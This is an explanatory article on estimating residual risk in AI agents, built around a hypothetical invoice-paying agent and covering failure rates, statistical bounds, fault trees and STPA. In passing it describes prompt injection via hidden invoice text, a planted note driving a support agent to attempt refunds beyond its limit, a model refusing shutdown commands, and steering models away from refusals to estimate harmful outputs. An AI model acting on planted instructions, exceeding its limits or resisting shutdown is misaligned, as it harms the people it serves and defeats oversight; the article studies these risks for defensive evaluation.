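# Measuring Residual Risk in Probabilistic AI Systems

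## What residual risk is and why "safe" is the wrong thing to declare

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a system once the safeguards shown to work are in place. It matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems are probabilistic, meaning they can give different outputs to the same input. One good result from such a system is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. Whoever deploys it has to estimate how often it fails and how much harm the failures cause, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

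At a hypothetical company, an AI agent pays 2,000 supplier invoices a day and sometimes pays wrongly. An agent is a language model inside a software loop that lets it call tools, read the results and act again. A yes or no to "Is it safe?" is less useful to the finance director than an estimate, with a margin of error, of how much risk remains given the checks around the agent. The director can weigh that estimate against the cost of adding another check or going back to clerks.

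### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and harm is damage to a person, an organisation or the environment. A failure is an event in which the system breaks a stated requirement, whether or not it causes harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) also counts any condition that can lead to harm as a hazard, but *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reserves the word for circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of harm. The broader definition suits a first analysis better because nobody yet knows which risks are acceptable.

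A deep fryer in a home kitchen shows the difference between a hazard, a failure and a harm. The hot oil is the hazard. If the thermostat sticks and the oil passes its maximum temperature, the fryer has failed, but a cook who notices and switches it off is not harmed. A child who pulls over a fryer that is working correctly is harmed even though nothing has failed.

Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product safety standards are based. Inherent risk is the risk before counting any safeguards, such as the risk of fire in a kitchen with no smoke alarm, fire blanket or cut-out switch. Residual risk is what remains after counting the safeguards that work, so an alarm with a flat battery doesn't count.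 *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly describes it as "risk remaining after risk treatment". Safeguards also introduce new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a designer who adds a fire suppression system and must then consider what happens when it fails.

Most failures do their damage over time. A kitchen fire that ruins only a pan if someone finds it in the first minute may destroy the house if it burns for twenty. An estimate of residual risk therefore needs four quantities, including likelihood and severity.

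| Quantity | Meaning | Kitchen fire | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How often failures happen, per unit of use | Fires per year of cooking | Wrong payments per payment made |
| Severity | How much harm a failure does | Anything from a burnt pan to a lost house | Anything from a small overpayment to a large sum gone for good |
| Detectability and detection time | The probability that a given check notices the failure, and the time from its start until someone or something able to act knows | The chance that the alarm sounds, and the minutes until somebody hears it | The chance that the monthly accounts reveal the error, and the days until they do |
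| Response time | The time from detection to containment | The minutes from hearing the alarm to putting the fire out | The hours from the alert until the error can cost nothing more |

A failure is contained once it can cause no further harm, whether or not anyone has repaired its cause. If a broken thermostat starts a fire, smothering the flames contains the fire even though the thermostat still needs repair.

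### Why the same system behaves differently from run to run

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how such a draw becomes an action, using the example of a support agent handling a refund dispute. In one run, the agent writes a command to look up the order. In another, a few tokens differ, and the agent writes a command to pass the case to a human. The two runs then receive different results from their tools, feed those results into the next step, and diverge further.

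Setting the "temperature", which controls how random the draw is, to zero removes less of the variation in output than people expect, even though the decoder then always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

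Shared hardware is the cause. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. Users cannot see this happening or control who else is on the server. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower, and in a separate timing trial the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. People who run their own servers can therefore get repeatable output if they accept the slowdown, but customers of a hosted service mostly don't have that option.

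A model's accuracy can also depend on the machine it runs on. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The spread disappeared when they used 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit.

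A test can also miss the effect entirely. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found that on one small model, inputs of 512 tokens showed no numerical disturbance at any batch size tested. At 384 tokens, more than half of the steps showed some disturbance at two of the three batch sizes. A tester who used only 512-token inputs would have wrongly concluded that the system was deterministic.

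Wording is a separate source of variation that repeating the same prompt does not reveal. *When Stability Fails (2026)* describes an experiment in which models received the same genetic data and one of two similarly worded requests for a ranked list of 20 genes. For some models, each wording gave stable answers across repeated runs, but the two wordings produced lists with almost no genes in common. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5 (2026)* makes the more general point that later models need less careful prompting but are still sensitive to phrasing, output format and the tools available. Outputs may also change when a provider updates the model or the software that serves it, even if the prompt stays the same.

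All of this compounds in agents, because each step depends on the one before. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, put 739 questions to a deployed documentation agent, ten times each. The agent found the correct page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. When two runs gave different answers, they most often first diverged at the search, and in a fifth of cases the first difference was only in how many searches the agent launched at the start. Even among runs that followed the same steps throughout, 185 pairs contradicted each other on the facts.

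Coding agents show the same pattern at larger scale. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the tokens. Repeating an identical evaluation changed the overall score by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation. The closest published case to the invoice agent is probably an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where one model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

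Much of this variation is harmless, such as an agent wording a payment note differently from one run to the next. But the same mechanism can also change the payment amount or the account number.

### The argument against declaring a system safe

Suppose the company tries its agent on a large batch of old invoices, sees no wrong payment and declares the agent safe. An agent that fails rarely would also be expected to pass this test. The test can rule out high failure rates but not low ones, so it supports only an upper bound, meaning the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. More testing without a failure lowers the bound but never brings it to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that after any number of hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, the odds of getting through the same number again are about even. Aircraft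 makers do have other evidence, because they can examine how the design works and why it should not fail. Bloomfield and Rushby believe this is not possible for present AI, whose inner workings come from training and are hard to understand in detail.

The bound applies only to the configured system that the company tested, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports experiments in which the information the agent received affected its results more than the choice of model did. A new prompt or supplier database may therefore matter more than a new model, but a company is much less likely to retest after changing the prompt or database. The evidence is also limited to the range of inputs tested. Khlaaf compares this to a self-driving car, whose fitness for a motorway in clear weather is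 no reason to send it into a city or a storm. Similarly, if an agent has been tested only on domestic invoices, a clean record does not show how well it handles foreign ones.

Any projection from past tests also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and somebody has to check that assumption. Suppliers redesign their invoices, fraudsters learn what gets through, and the provider replaces the model. NIST warns that some risks are latent at one stage and grow as a system adapts and evolves. Declarations of safety usually have no expiry date, even though the evidence behind them becomes outdated.

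A system can also cause harm while meeting every requirement. According to Khlaaf, the central confusion in AI safety work is that developers treat a system as safe if it does what they intended, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm the intended behaviour may cause. Bloomfield and Rushby add accidents in which every component works to its specification but an unforeseen interaction causes damage. Suppose a criminal persuades the company's accounts office to change the bank details it holds for a genuine supplier. The agent then pays an approved invoice, in full and on time, to the account on file. The company loses the money, even though the agent has broken no rule and its failure count stays at zero.

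Last, a yes-or-no label throws away what a decision-maker has to compare. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve separate measures of an agent's behaviour and keep the frequency of violations apart from their severity. Their combined safety score is

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

with a severity of 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. Now take two made-up agents. One commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks, and the other a serious violation in 1%. Both score 0.99. Yet the first needs somebody to tidy up after it, and the second perhaps should not run without a hard block on its worst action. If a score with two ingredients can merge these cases, the word "safe" merges a great many more, and it has no room at all for how quickly anyone would notice. Nor can a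 buyer assume that a cleverer model settles the matter. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose much faster.

### What the other positions get right

Safety engineering standards define safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, not from all risk. As Khlaaf describes the practice, analysts identify the hazards, set the risk they will tolerate from each, and build protective functions to meet a target probability of failure. For large airliners, the target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. Used this way, "safe" is a reasonable shorthand, and the argument above does not apply to it. But the shorthand only works if readers can look up the tolerated risk, the conditions and the evidence, which most announcements that an AI product is safe do not provide.

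NIST uses "safe" in both senses. Measure 2.6 in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for regular evaluation of safety risks. Before deployment, a system must be "demonstrated to be safe", and the measure requires that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". The system must also be able to "fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The safety metrics should cover reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times for failures.

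In Measure 2.6, "safe" is best read as meaning that residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance. If it meant free of risk, the condition about residual risk would be redundant. *Framing Risk* supports this reading, since it warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance, so one that has never done so cannot meet the measure, however well its tests go.

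A more ambitious position is that the worst events should be ruled out by guarantees rather than assigned probabilities. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found that all five use deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events and probabilities for everything else. They want the same for advanced AI but concede that the opacity of current models is an obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby are more doubtful and call existing proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. They prefer to surround the AI with simpler, conventional components that engineers can verify.

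For the invoice agent, a rule in the payment system can reject every transfer above a fixed limit, whatever the model writes. The company could then claim that no single payment will exceed the limit, provided that the rule's code is correct and the agent has no other way to make payments. This removes payments above the limit from the risk estimate, but wrong payments below it can still add up, and the company needs evidence that both conditions hold.

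Khlaaf's other objection is the hardest to answer because it applies to measuring risk as much as to declaring a system safe. Hardware parts break at random, from wear or radiation, so a manufacturer can record how often they do. Software failures are systematic, meaning each has a definite cause that only a change to the design or its documentation can remove. Khlaaf argues that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and distracts from the design flaws that matter. She thinks machine learning makes this problem worse, because designers decide how a model learns without determining what it learns.

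Wrong payments occur at some frequency in the company's traffic, and people can count them, because the mix of invoices varies and the model samples its outputs. This is true even though an agent that misreads credit notes may misread nearly all of them, with little randomness. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this kind of statistical testing but consider it demanding even for a target as modest as one failure in a thousand, because testers must draw cases at random from the real pattern of use and judge every outcome correctly.

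The resulting figure describes the agent only on that stream of invoices, whereas a valve's failure rate can be a property of the valve itself. If the share of credit notes doubles, the agent's failure rate may jump even though the software hasn't changed. Failures with a common cause also arrive in clusters, so a calculation that treats them as independent will underestimate how bad the worst day will be. Even careful counting of failures does not identify the flaw behind them, so somebody still has to look for hazards, which is where Khlaaf would start. Her own framework still uses probability, ranking each hazard by its probability multiplied by its severity within an "operational design domain", the set of conditions for which the designers built the system.

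## Stating exactly what is being measured

A failure rate describes one system doing one kind of work, so the first task is to write down which system, which work and what counts as a failure. The table lists these for the invoice agent, using invented entries.

| Item | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Configured system | One numbered version of the model, prompt, supplier file and payment tool, plus a payment limit and an account check that run outside the model |
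| Failure | A payment leaves the company's bank in the wrong amount, to an account other than the one on file for that supplier, or for an invoice already paid |
| Harm | Money the company cannot get back, or a supplier left without money it is owed |
| People affected | The company's owners and staff, and its suppliers |
| Exposure unit | One invoice paid |
| Time horizon | One year at 2,000 invoices a day, or until the configuration changes |

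The configured system has a version number because test results apply only to the set-up that produced them. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, even gives evidence an expiry date. The entry should also include the safeguards because, as Srivastava points out, a model with a good benchmark score may still rely on an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality.

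### Defining the failure

A failure has to be an event that two people would count the same way from the same records. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard. "The aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular, whereas a radar operator can check whether "the aircraft comes closer to another than the minimum separation." "The agent handles a payment improperly" has the same defect as the first description.

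Suppose that the agent makes 2,000 payments in a day. It sends two to the wrong account, makes six a day late and puts the wrong reference on another twelve. The failure rate is 0.1% if "wrong payment" means only a payment to the wrong account, 0.4% if it also includes late payments, and 1% if it includes wrong references as well. If this month's report gives 1% and next month's gives 0.1%, the agent may have improved or the second report may have used a narrower definition, and more testing won't show which.

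The definition also has to specify the stage at which a failure counts. Srivastava describes an invented customer-support agent that reads a planted note and tries to issue a refund above its limit. Its reply to the customer looks sensible, so anyone grading the replies would miss the attempt. After the owners add a check on the server, the agent still attempts such refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts goes through. Counting attempts would therefore give a very different failure rate from counting completed refunds. For the invoice agent, a failure is a payment that has left the bank, so the account check lowers the failure rate by stopping some errors before that point.

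This definition excludes invoices that the agent never pays, because it measures errors per invoice paid. The company therefore needs a separate rate of missed invoices per invoice received.

### Choosing the unit

Suppose the agent pays 0.1% of invoices wrongly. That sounds rare, but at 2,000 invoices a day it means two wrong payments on an average day. If p is the chance that any one payment is wrong, the chance that it is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n payments in a row are all right is (1 − p)^n. So

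chance of at least one failure in n payments = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001 and n = 2,000, the answer is 86%.

| Period | Invoices paid | Chance of at least one wrong payment | Expected number of wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| One day | 2,000 | 86% | 2 |
| Five days | 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 10 |

The conversion also works backwards. If the finance director wants no more than a 5% chance of a wrong payment on any day, the agent may fail on only about one invoice in 39,000. To keep the chance at 5% over 100 days, it may fail on only about one in 3.9 million.

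The formula assumes that failures are independent and equally likely on every invoice. Suppose instead that wrong payments come only from a batch of 20 credit notes that arrives one day in ten, and that all 20 are paid wrongly. The chance of at least one wrong payment on a given day drops from 86% to 10%, but the expected number is still two a day, because averages add up whether or not events are independent. The expected number is therefore the safer figure for routine errors, while the chance of at least one suits events so serious that a single occurrence matters.

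Financial measures need the same care. Srivastava separates the total value that a business handles from the part that AI influenced, the decisions that a failure affected, the decisions that ended in harm, and the extra loss compared with a stated alternative. The value of all the invoices is not an estimate of what the company might lose. If the agent replaced clerks who made more mistakes, the extra loss could be negative.

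### An unsettled definition in EU law

The choice of unit has legal consequences too. The European Union's AI Act, which imposes heavier duties on riskier systems, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that every part of this definition can be read in more than one way. It compares the definition to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of today. Similarly, the probability of harm from an AI system may be tiny per interaction and high per year.

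Severity is no easier to measure. The Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and the European Commission has accepted that it cannot put a monetary value on the impact on rights in general. Courts sometimes do so in particular cases. One court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data the Commission had transferred unlawfully.

The largest differences come from the word "combination". Suppose one system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing €10 million of harm, and another has a one-in-ten chance of causing €500. Multiplying probability by severity gives expected annual harms of €10 and €50, so a regulator with a threshold of €20 would treat only the second system as high-risk. A regulator who screens for severity first would drop the second system and examine the first, while one who screens for probability first would do the reverse.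 Under a fourth reading, the regulator also weighs the system's purpose and the cost of regulating it, which would explain why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies this weighing, with severity considered first, because it prohibits some practices regardless of how probable the harm is. This is a legal interpretation, and they found no official method of calculation that would confirm it. They worry about "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever reading gives it the lowest classification. A company could also collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. They recommend requiring estimates under several readings, which for the invoice agent would mean reporting both the 0.1% and the 86%.

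### Three routes to harm

A failure rate covers only some of the harm an AI system can do. Srivastava distinguishes between harm that follows a failure, harm that occurs while the system works as intended, and harm from misuse, in which someone uses the system for a purpose it was not meant for.

Testers can measure the failure route fairly directly. They run the agent on a representative sample of invoices and count the wrong payments. They then cause wrong payments on purpose, in a controlled setting, to see how often the safeguards prevent a loss.

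Those tests don't detect harm from intended behaviour, because the agent passes them. Suppose company policy is to pay suppliers on the last permitted day, and the agent follows it perfectly. The clerks used to pay small suppliers early, and one of those suppliers now runs out of cash. The expected loss is the probability of such harm multiplied by its expected severity, with no failure term, and the evidence for it has to come from the suppliers.

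Misuse depends on people who adapt. The expected loss from misuse is the probability of an attempt, times the probability that the attempt succeeds against the controls, times the expected severity of a success. The earlier case of the criminal who gets the accounts office to change a supplier's bank details is an example. Evidence comes from people who attack the system on the company's behalf, and it applies only to the version they attacked and the level of effort they put in. Touzet and colleagues say that an attacker's first 100 failed attempts inform the next one. The formula for repeated independent trials would therefore understate the chance of an eventual breach.

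Some events fit two routes. Hidden text in an invoice might trick the agent into paying the wrong account, which is both misuse and a failure. The company should count that loss once. If nobody knows how much the routes overlap, adding their expected losses gives an upper limit on the total expected loss.

### The expected-loss equation

For the failure route, R-BED combines the estimates as follows:

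expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity given both.

The result is a loss per exposure unit for one configured system. Srivastava illustrates it with a hypothetical agent that fails in 4% of its sessions. With no independent safeguard, 80% of failures cause harm averaging 60 units of currency, so the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92 per session. With a limit check on the server, only 1% of failures cause harm. Average severity rises to 70 because the remaining harms are the larger ones, but the expected loss falls to 0.028. The failure rate stays at 4%, so a team tracking only that rate would see no benefit from the check.

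The second and third factors account for detection and response. If the company notices a wrong payment within the hour and the bank returns the money, the failure causes no loss.

The equation follows from the rules of conditional probability if the company fixes the route, exposure unit, time horizon and type of harm in advance. Each factor must also come from the right cases. For example, the average severity must cover only the wrong payments that caused harm. Severity needs a scale on which averages make sense, such as euros or hours of outage. Srivastava assesses damage to trust or reputation separately, for instance as the probability that it reaches a stated level. Because the result is an average, it can be small even if the system could cause a ruinous loss.

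Srivastava says R-BED has not yet been empirically validated and lists seven untested hypotheses about its usefulness. The lack of testing leaves open whether organisations can estimate the three factors well enough to make better decisions. That is harder than multiplying the factors, a step the lack of testing does not cast doubt on.

### Finding the scenarios

The equation can be applied only to particular failures and harms. Safety engineers find these by building scenarios, each a chain of events that leads from a hazard, past the safeguards that might interrupt the chain, to a harm.

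A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event. The analyst asks what could directly cause it and joins the answers with AND gates, where every cause is necessary, or OR gates, where any one is enough. The analyst then repeats the question for each cause, stopping where failure data are available, according to *Fault tree*, a glossary entry from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. Suppose the event is "money goes to an account that is not the supplier's". On one branch, this happens only if the agent enters a wrong account number and the account check misses it. On another, a false entry in the supplier file is enough, because the check compares payments with that file. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) treats such single causes as likely weak links. It also warns that identical parts can fail together, which would apply if the account check ran on the same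 model as the agent.

An event tree works forwards from a fault. After a wrong payment, the first question might be whether anyone notices before the recipient withdraws the money. If someone does, the next is whether the bank returns it. Each question splits the tree into one branch per answer. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its outcome, as long as each probability takes account of the earlier answers. A fault tree can supply the probability for a complicated step in an event tree, so the two methods work well together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces their first large-scale use to a 1975 study of US nuclear reactors.

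Fault trees and event trees both depend on somebody thinking of the fault. NASA states that a fault tree contains only the faults the analyst judges realistic. It also treats each event as either happening or not, which suits a blocked payment better than a partly recovered one. An event tree cannot show harm from a starting fault that nobody listed. Jackson and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

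Fault trees also tend to miss accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas describe car ferries in Washington State that came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, and the ferry's motion triggered it. Every part had worked as designed. Their method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for such interactions, whereas fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis focus on broken components. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) draws the same contrast.

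STPA has four steps. Analysts list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, map who or what controls each process and what feedback they get, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why those actions might occur. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies these steps to an AI agent inside a company and checks whether each control action could lead to harm if it is not taken, is taken, happens at the wrong time or lasts for the wrong length of time. The table shows the same checks for two actions in the invoice example.

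| Control action | Absent when needed | Present when harmful | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an invoice | A supplier goes without money it is owed | The agent pays the same invoice twice | The agent pays before the warehouse confirms delivery | Does not apply to a single payment |
| The finance team suspends the agent | Wrong payments continue | Suppliers wait although the agent is working properly | The team acts after the day's payments have left | The team restarts the agent before finding the cause, or leaves it off until invoices are overdue |

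*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a close parallel to the second row, in which an engineer may shut down a model too late, after it has refused several commands, or too early, before the model is clearly unresponsive.

In the last step, the analyst asks how the agent could, for example, pay an invoice twice. Suppose the agent pays an invoice, and the supplier, who has heard nothing, sends it again that afternoon. The list of paid invoices updates only overnight, so the agent checks it, finds no payment and pays again. The agent, the list and the supplier have all worked as expected, so an analyst looking for broken parts could easily miss the problem. A better model would not help, but updating the list after every payment would fix it.

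Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so their report is weaker evidence than an independent trial. Mylius claims less and allows that other systematic methods might reach similar results. He also cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Fixing those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

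STPA produces no probabilities, and it can overlook a person or program missing from the map of controls. It also treats the model as one controller among several, so it does little to explain why the model misreads a particular invoice. For the invoice agent, it makes sense to use STPA first to widen the list of scenarios, then draw trees for those that need numbers. Some routes to harm will still be missing. Srivastava's rule is to record the risk of any route without adequate evidence as unresolved rather than zero.

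## Estimating how often the system fails from tests

To estimate the probability of failure, the first term in the expected-loss equation, the company runs the agent on test invoices and counts the wrong payments. The calculation is simple, but it depends on conditions that AI tests often don't meet. All figures for the invoice agent are again invented.

### When no test fails

Suppose the company draws 3,000 invoices at random from those it receives, and the agent pays every one correctly. The chance of n correct payments in a row is again (1 − p)^n, where p is the true chance of a wrong payment, so a larger p makes a clean run less likely. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has a chance of only 1 − c, where c is the confidence level:

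(1 − p)^n = 1 − c, so upper bound = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

| Clean tests | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Wrong payments a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Just under 10% | 200 |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 20 |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | 2 |

So an agent that passes 3,000 tests without an error could still make two wrong payments a day. An agent with that error rate would pass all the tests about one time in twenty.

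The "rule of three" is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answers by dividing three by the number of clean tests. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 99% confidence, the three becomes 4.6, so the company would need about 4,600 clean tests to reach the same 0.1%.

The 95% describes the testing method, not this particular agent. If the company tested many systems this way, the bound would be too low for at most one in twenty. That guarantee holds only if the company fixes the number of tests in advance and counts every one. For example, a team might run a batch of 3,000 tests, see a failure, make a cosmetic change and try again. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, ten such attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one batch with no failures, and a report on that batch alone would be worthless.

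### When some tests fail

If k tests fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is 1 − c. For one failure at 95% confidence, this means solving

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05.

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. The spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the answer for any k.

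| Failures in 3,000 tests | Observed rate | Upper bound | Wrong payments a day at the bound | Tests needed for a bound of 0.1% with this many failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 2.0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 3.2 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 4.2 | About 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 7.0 | About 10,500 |

A team that finds a failure usually wants to fix its cause. The repaired agent is a new configured system, so the count starts again from zero. The team also needs new invoices for testing, because it has adjusted the agent to the old ones.

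### Repeated runs of the same invoice

The calculation assumes that each test is an independent sample. A company that has only 300 invoice templates might run each one ten times and report 3,000 tests without a failure. If the layout of the template decides whether the agent reads it correctly, the nine extra runs of each template add no information. The 3,000 tests then count as only 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, or 20 wrong payments a day.

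Usually the template decides part of the outcome and chance decides the rest. Statisticians describe the split with a correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 if runs of the same template are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per template, the number of independent tests that would give the same precision is roughly

effective tests = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

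| Correlation between runs | Effective tests out of 3,000 | Approximate upper bound | Wrong payments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 11 |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 20 |

A test with no failures gives no information about ρ because every run has the same result. Without evidence from a similar agent or from errors that occur more often, the cautious choice is to count each template once, however many times it was run. The same problem arises with different invoices from one supplier, because they tend to share a layout.

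For a fixed number of runs, it is always best to use a new invoice each time. Repeats make sense only because new invoices cost more, since a clerk has to prepare each one and establish the right answer. The most efficient number of runs per invoice is

m = √[(cost of a new invoice ÷ cost of a run) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ].

If an invoice costs €5 to prepare, a run costs €0.05 and ρ is 0.5, the best number of runs per invoice is ten. A budget of €3,000 then covers 545 invoices with ten runs each, which gives about 990 effective tests. With one run per invoice, the same budget covers 594 invoices and gives 594 effective tests. If ρ is 0.9, the best number of runs per invoice falls to about three.

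Repeated runs can also expose failures that a single run would probably miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the top-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The 74% and 17.9% figures are shares of requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not failure rates per answer. Still, they show that a refusal on one run is weak evidence about the next thousand. The safety ranking of two of the models also reversed after about 1,000 answers per request.

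Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation directly in agents by running each task five times. They score a task's outcome consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, the score has to be reported with the success rate.

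Consistency was low across all 15 models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or changed its data format, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. In the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

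Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task. Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their average success rate than older models' was. But on one of the two benchmarks, recent models are not noticeably better at giving lower confidence to the tasks they got wrong. The invoice company would need that ability to send doubtful payments to a clerk.

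### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

With thousands of tests, a program or another language model often does the marking. Its mistakes change the count. If the grader catches a share S of wrong payments and wrongly flags a share f of correct ones, the share it flags is p × S + (1 − p) × f. Rearranging gives

true failure rate = (flagged share − f) ÷ (S − f).

Suppose the grader catches 90% of wrong payments, wrongly flags 0.5% of correct ones, and flags 21 payments out of 3,000. Taken at face value, the flagged share of 0.7% would mean 14 wrong payments a day. Correcting for the grader's errors lowers the estimate to 0.22%, or between four and five a day. But the 15 or so false alarms add noise, and the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or 11 a day.

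When failures are rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in f, because f is about as large as the failure rate the company wants to measure. If the grader's false-alarm rate is 0.7% rather than 0.5%, the corrected estimate drops to zero. A company that tried the grader on 1,000 correct payments and saw five false alarms could not tell those two rates apart.

The company can improve on this with little work by having a clerk check the 21 flagged payments. If the clerk confirms that six are failures, the company no longer has to allow for false alarms, only for failures that the grader missed. The estimate stays at 0.22%, and the upper bound falls to 0.44%, or about nine failures a day. To find out how many failures the grader misses, the company can test it on payments that somebody has deliberately made wrong, although the grader may be better at catching planted errors than natural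 ones.

The answer key can be wrong too. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly.

### Failures too rare to count

Direct counting becomes expensive quickly, because a failure ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests. Importance sampling gets round this by testing an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Each failure counts in proportion to how likely the real model was to produce that same output:

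estimated failure rate = average of [failure (1 or 0) × chance of the output under the real model ÷ its chance under the altered model].

Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each failing output is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. Each failure then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the real model is 0.01%. Testing the real model directly would take about 10,000 runs on average to produce one failure.

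Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a fixed pattern, which pushes the model away from refusing, to its internal activations. They kept the result close to the real model by blending the two, or by letting the altered model write only the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

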